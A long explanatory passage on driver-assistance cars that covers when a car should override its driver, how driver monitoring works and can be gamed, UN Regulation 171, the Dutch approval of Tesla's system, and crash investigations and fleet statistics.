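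A car that can block its driver's input may do so when it has misread the road. A driver may need to accelerate hard to clear a railway crossing, avoid a lorry coming up behind, or get away from an attacker. If glare or dust makes the car detect an obstacle that isn't there, blocking her input would keep her in danger. Supervised driving relies on the driver to correct the system's mistakes, and a system that can overrule her may block those corrections. This also complicates responsibility, because a Level 2 driver is answerable for everything the car does, including what it does after blocking her input.

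A car that obeys the pedal also behaves like every older car, which drivers understand. But older cars can't tell that a street is about to end, so their behavior is a weak reason for a car that can tell to ignore that information.

Whether a car should override its driver depends heavily on how often it would refuse a command the driver meant to give. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers in a large fleet floor the accelerator a million times a year, that 100 of those presses are mistakes, and that half of the mistakes end in a crash if the car obeys. A broad rule would refuse any press that looks unusual, while a narrow rule would refuse only where the road ends or is blocked.

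| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken presses refused | 90 | 60 |
| Deliberate presses refused | 1,000 | 50 |
| Crashes prevented | 45 | 30 |
| Crashes caused, if 1% of false refusals end in one | 10 | 0.5 |
| Crashes caused, if 10% do | 100 | 5 |

Under the broad rule, the car refuses 90% of mistaken presses and only 0.1% of deliberate ones, but mistakes are so rare that more than nine in ten refusals are wrong. The broad rule does slightly better than the narrow rule if false refusals are mostly harmless, but it causes more crashes than it prevents if they are often dangerous. A carmaker that doesn't know how dangerous false refusals are should choose the narrow rule.

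The car could also limit the input instead of refusing it. For example, it could hold its speed at the limit for two seconds, sound a warning, and then obey if the driver lifts her foot and presses again. An unconscious driver can't do that, and a driver who has confused the pedals gets a chance to notice. A driver with a good reason to accelerate loses about two seconds, which is acceptable on a quiet street but may be too long on a railway crossing. The car could shorten the delay if a camera shows that the driver is awake and looking ahead.

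An autonomous car should treat braking differently from accelerating. When the driver presses the brake pedal, the car should brake even if its software would not have done so. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, but it usually leaves time to correct the mistake and makes any crash ahead less severe.

### Who prevails when judgements conflict

Designers can settle most conflicts by considering who has the better view, whether the action can be undone and how much time there is.

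| Conflict | Who probably sees better | Can it be undone? | Time | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent says a bus's signals are off, but a stopped car detects them | The car | Waiting can, but hitting a child can't | Minutes | The car waits and gets a second opinion |
| An agent suggests a way round a blocked street | The agent for the closure, the car for nearby traffic | Mostly, at low speed | Minutes | The agent chooses the route, but the car stops if anything enters it |
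| The driver brakes and the car would keep going | Often unclear | Usually | Seconds | The driver |
| The car brakes on a road that looks clear, and the driver touches the accelerator | Often unclear | Braking can, unless someone is close behind | A second or two | The car, unless the driver presses firmly |
| The driver floors the accelerator where a street ends | The car, if its map and cameras agree | A high-speed crash can't | A second or two | The car limits its speed, unless she releases the pedal and presses again |
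| The driver accelerates off a railway crossing and the car would stop | The driver | Neither choice, if a train is coming | Seconds | The driver, without delay |

In most rows, control goes to whoever wants the action that is easier to undo. In Austin, this rule would have kept the taxi behind the stop arms, since it could still have passed the bus a minute later. The railway crossing is an exception because stopping there is dangerous, so designers have to list such places in advance.

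Remote agents should have more authority once a vehicle has stopped and someone must decide what to do next. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent phoned 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. An agent can't help in the same way while a car is moving, because an answer might take five seconds, and at 35 mph, the limit on the Austin street, a car travels nearly 80 metres in that time.

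The software also has to judge whether it or the driver sees better, and it may be wrong, for instance when glare blinds a camera. Before a car limits a driver's acceleration, it should have evidence from at least two sources that don't fail together, such as a map that shows the end of the street and a camera that detects the house. If the sources disagree, the car should follow the driver's input.

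## Checking in service that operators supervise as intended

Letting the driver overrule the car makes her safer only if she is watching the road. After a vehicle goes on sale, its maker can check whether drivers are doing so, using cameras and logs from the whole fleet. A regulator can test the system and demand some of the maker's data. A court looks at one driver and one crash, usually years later. All of them must infer trust from behaviour, mostly from signs of whether the driver is paying attention.

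### From steering torque to lockout

The oldest form of driver monitoring uses a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel. Hands on the rim usually pull it slightly to one side. If the sensor detects no pull for some time, the software classifies the wheel as unheld. Many newer cars have a camera that films the driver's face, often under infrared light so it works at night. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes to determine whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or something else.

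When either check fails, the car shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration, and then tells the driver to take control. If she doesn't respond, the car stops. The system may temporarily lock out a driver who repeatedly ignores warnings.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Hands off the wheel | A light grip, a weight hung on the wheel, and where the driver is looking |
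| Gaze camera | Eyes or head turned away from the road | Eyes hidden by some sunglasses, and a driver who looks ahead while thinking of something else |
| Escalating warnings | A driver who does not respond | A driver who responds and then looks away again |
| Lockout | Repeated failures at the earlier steps | Any inattention that those steps missed |

A lockout gives drivers a reason to obey the warnings, but it can also hand manual control to someone who is too tired to drive.

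### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Cameras have the most trouble detecting a driver who looks at the road without attending to it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that current eye tracking cannot identify such a driver. The UN's rules for these systems acknowledge the same limit.

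Suppose that in 100 minutes of supervised driving, a driver looks away from the road for 8 minutes and daydreams while facing it for another 12. A camera that tracked her gaze perfectly would detect only 8 of her 20 inattentive minutes. If its warnings cut her time looking away to 2 minutes, but she spent the other 6 daydreaming instead, the manufacturer would measure a 75% improvement even though she was inattentive for just as long.

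Even a driver who sees a hazard may wait for the car to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which the car, after about half an hour of nearly faultless automated driving, failed to avoid a stationary object in its lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, despite instructions about the system's limits and, for some, reminders to supervise. Gaze monitoring would have recorded these 21 drivers as attentive. They overtrusted the car, since they had the information they needed but expected the car to act on it.

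### Attention over weeks of use

Trust grows with experience, so a first-day test can miss lapses in supervision that develop later. In a study published in 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. After a month, drivers using a Volvo system that steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

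In 2024 the same two institutions reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system, for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles, the drivers received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the torque sensor to register. Warnings escalated 64% less often after the first week, but drivers also spent more time on other things, so they had learned to satisfy the attention checks rather than to supervise the system.

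Both studies were small and used cars that checked drivers' hands rather than their eyes, so drivers of cars with gaze cameras may behave differently. The results still suggest that a regulator should test attention in the fourth week as well as the first. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) cites the NTSB's March 2026 finding that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal US crashes.

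### UN Regulation 171

Many countries outside the United States approve vehicles under common UN rules. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems (Level 2). It warns that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less. It therefore requires manufacturers to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and to prevent overreliance as far as they can foresee it.

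The original text sets the latest times for each response to a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h:

| Seconds after looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control | 433 m |
| 18 | Start bringing the car to a safe stop | 600 m |

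Makers should warn drivers sooner, as they are allowed to. In the earlier example, the car failed to detect a stopped lorry, and the driver had only 3.6 seconds to respond. She could have spent all of that time looking at her phone before the first warning was due.

Drivers can also game the limits. A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would watch the road 4% of the time. The regulation requires manufacturers to counter such repeated glances but lets them choose how.

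The first request to hold the wheel is due after the driver's hands have been off it for 5 seconds, or 10 if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. If continued inattention makes the car start an emergency stop more than once, the system must stay off for the rest of the drive.

Other clauses deal with expectations. The system must warn the driver when it detects that it is nearing one of its limits, and the maker must document any limits the system cannot detect. The system must be able to adjust speed to the curve of the road, so the commuter's car, which does not slow for bends, would not comply. The driver's accelerator must override the system's speed control, as it did in the Texas crash.

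Makers may not describe a system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. But the regulation acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that drivers read or understand what makers tell them.

The rules on keeping hands on the wheel have since loosened. In June 2026 a UN committee adopted a second series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. ETSC describes the new rules as allowing hands-off driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the car starts without the driver's confirmation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but objected that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

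### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for use in the Netherlands. The system didn't fully comply with Regulation 171, so RDW used an EU exemption for new technology that requires the applicant to show at least equivalent safety. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that FSD differed from other systems mainly in letting drivers keep their hands off the wheel at almost any speed, not only on motorways.

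Driver monitoring was central to the case for equivalence. In April, RDW said that sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and her hands are available to take the wheel, and that persistent inattention leads to a temporary lockout. It called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of this monitoring. By June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* said "at least as safe" instead, which is closer to what the exemption requires.

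RDW had good evidence about the car. It reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over 3,000 hours of testing, and data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with FSD. It compared Teslas with FSD to recent Teslas without it, a fairer baseline than the average US car. After the Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety claims, RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

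There is much less public evidence about drivers. ETSC asked RDW how the system treats a driver who is holding a phone, how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and how RDW had assessed overreliance over days, weeks and months. RDW's June explanation gives no figures on any of these. Test mileage can't provide this evidence if the drivers are employees, who have more reason to stay alert than a customer who has been using the system for ten weeks. In Finland, for instance, Tesla's test permits covered its own drivers.

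Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". It also points out that before a driver with her hands in her lap can correct a mistake, she has to find a steering wheel that may be turning, while still watching the traffic. A gaze camera does not solve this physical problem.

Tesla has since made changes that address some of these concerns:

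- On 3 November RDW approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, for the car's display and manual. Germany had called "Full Self-Driving" somewhat misleading, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026).
- The same update cut the most that drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero at each start. The original text of Regulation 171 forbids any such default offset.
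- On 16 November, as Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa* reports, RDW approved earlier attention warnings and a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Looking away during a manoeuvre can now count at once as a full violation.

These changes apply where the driver would have the least time to respond to an error. Even with them, monitoring can't detect that a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about work.

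An EU committee may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission still expects technical changes first and that twelve member states have recognised the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

### The position in the United States

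US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them afterwards. No federal safety standard requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver, but NHTSA can treat weak monitoring as a defect and seek a recall. In its open investigations of FSD, NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

Tesla has therefore been able to relax monitoring in one market while tightening it in another. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that US drivers have not had to hold the wheel at any speed since 2024, when Tesla switched to monitoring them with the cabin camera, and that the company has recently reduced its reminders. Although texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, Musk told shareholders in late 2025 that Tesla would soon, in effect, allow drivers to do it while using FSD, which implies that they need not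 supervise the system.

States can also act on marketing. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" misleadingly.

The US does better than Europe at collecting crash reports. The EU has no agency like NHTSA to gather them, and ETSC says this leaves Europe "driving blind". RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, but those reports go to the regulator rather than the public.

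### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee was at the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

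The operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and her phone was streaming a television programme. She told investigators that she had been looking at the system's display. Her expectations of the car are unknown, but her behaviour is consistent with a belief that it could drive without her supervision.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with supervising a system that usually works. Uber had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, so it had evidence of overtrust that it didn't use. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

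### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had examined 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

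When NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency attributed this overtrust to Autopilot's design, which let the system operate in many places it wasn't suited to and monitored drivers too weakly to keep them engaged there.

Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers engaged the system away from motorways, and suspension for repeated inattention. The day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, so that part was least likely to reach the drivers who trusted the car most.

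### The $243 million verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed control. He testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

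In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that no car of the time could have prevented the crash while the driver was pressing the accelerator. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla has said it would appeal.

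The jury held Tesla liable for both the system's design and its warnings, but juries don't publish their reasoning. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can still be liable when a driver admits fault, if it helped create the expectation the driver relied on, but it doesn't show how many other drivers had that expectation.

### Fatal crashes in the November 2026 filings

In Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, the headline figure comes from Tesla's reports to NHTSA. News reports that autumn described these crashes:

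| Crash in 2026 | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May, near Naples, Florida | A Model 3 hit an overturned lorry on a motorway before 4 a.m. | 3 |
| 22 August, Vineland, New Jersey | A Model Y crossed the central reservation and hit an oncoming SUV | 1 |
| 12 September, El Dorado Hills, California | A Model Y left the road, hit a tree and caught fire | 3 |

Tesla listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in all three. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* explains that this status covers the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may have taken control during that time. At 71 mph, the speed in the Florida report, a car travels about 950 metres in 30 seconds.

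The filings therefore don't establish whether the automation was driving or what the drivers expected of it. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions and software versions as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD, as Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* points out for the Florida and California cases. In the Florida crash, as in the Jiangxi one, there was an obstacle in the lane that a driver who trusted the car might not have been looking for. But the lorry was hard to see in the dark, so an attentive driver might have hit it too.

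### How fleet figures mislead

Crash counts are the most public indicator of operator supervision. Tesla reported 207 crashes involving driver assistance in May 2026, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*, and 264 in September, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*. The count rose by 28%, but the crash rate would have fallen if drivers used the systems for 40% more miles. Late reports also distort the monthly figures. For example, the Florida crash in the UA.News article happened in May but appeared among September's filings.

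An absence of crashes can mislead too. RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant", and the distance may include manual driving. US roads have roughly one death per 130 million km (80 million miles). At that rate, a fleet no safer than average would have an 83% chance of covering 24 million km without a death.

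Attention warnings per hour seem to track trust more closely, but the count depends on the threshold for issuing a warning. Tesla's earlier warnings in Europe should raise the count and its fewer reminders in the US should lower it, even if drivers behave as before. Lockout counts have the same problem. The share of miles driven with automation engaged can rise because drivers trust the car more, because the car handles more roads, or because a driver has moved and now commutes by motorway.

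### When takeovers fall by half

Suppose that over a year, unprompted takeovers in a fleet drop from 10 to 5 per 1,000 miles, and the maker announces that the car has become twice as good. The table gives three invented explanations, all consistent with the announcement. A dangerous plan here is one that the driver should stop.

| Per 1,000 miles | Last year | Better vehicle | Less watchful drivers | Better-calibrated drivers |
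|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Dangerous plans that drivers stop | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Needless takeovers | 6 | 3.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total takeovers | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dangerous plans that drivers miss | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |

Drivers miss fewer than half as many dangerous plans as before if the vehicle improved, but three times as many if they stopped watching. In the last column, the car is no better, but drivers have learned which surprises are harmless. A regulator who saw only the total could reward a maker whose drivers had become more than seven times as exposed to danger as drivers in a fleet whose vehicles had improved.

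To separate these cases, the maker first needs a count of dangerous plans that doesn't depend on drivers noticing them. It can randomly sample stretches of driving, including those without a takeover, and have reviewers look for dangerous plans. In 5,000 sampled miles, they should find about 25 if the car hasn't changed and 10 if it has improved, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The reviewers need recordings from sensors good enough to reveal what the car missed.

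That count distinguishes a better vehicle from the other two explanations. To tell careless drivers from well-calibrated ones, the maker has to score the takeovers against the same sample, using the hit and false alarm rates from signal detection. Drivers stop 80% of the dangerous plans in the last column, but only 40% in the column before it. Takeover timing also helps. If drivers used to brake two seconds after a hazard came into view and now take four, they are probably watching less, even if they still prevent the crash.

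Comparing takeover rates before and after software updates takes less work. If the rate halves in the week of an update, among new and experienced owners alike, that suggests the vehicle has changed, while a slow fall under unchanged software suggests the drivers have. The maker should compare the same drivers on the same roads, because people who have had a fright may stop using the system on difficult routes, which also lowers the rate.

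Attention needs a separate test. Researchers can flash a small light at the edge of a volunteer's vision at random moments and ask her to press a button when she notices it. Slow or missed responses can show that her mind is elsewhere while her eyes are on the road. The task may keep her more alert than usual, so her results will probably be better than those of drivers who only watch the road. If volunteers respond much more slowly in their third month than in their first, the maker has good reason to doubt that its takeover rate is falling because the car has improved.
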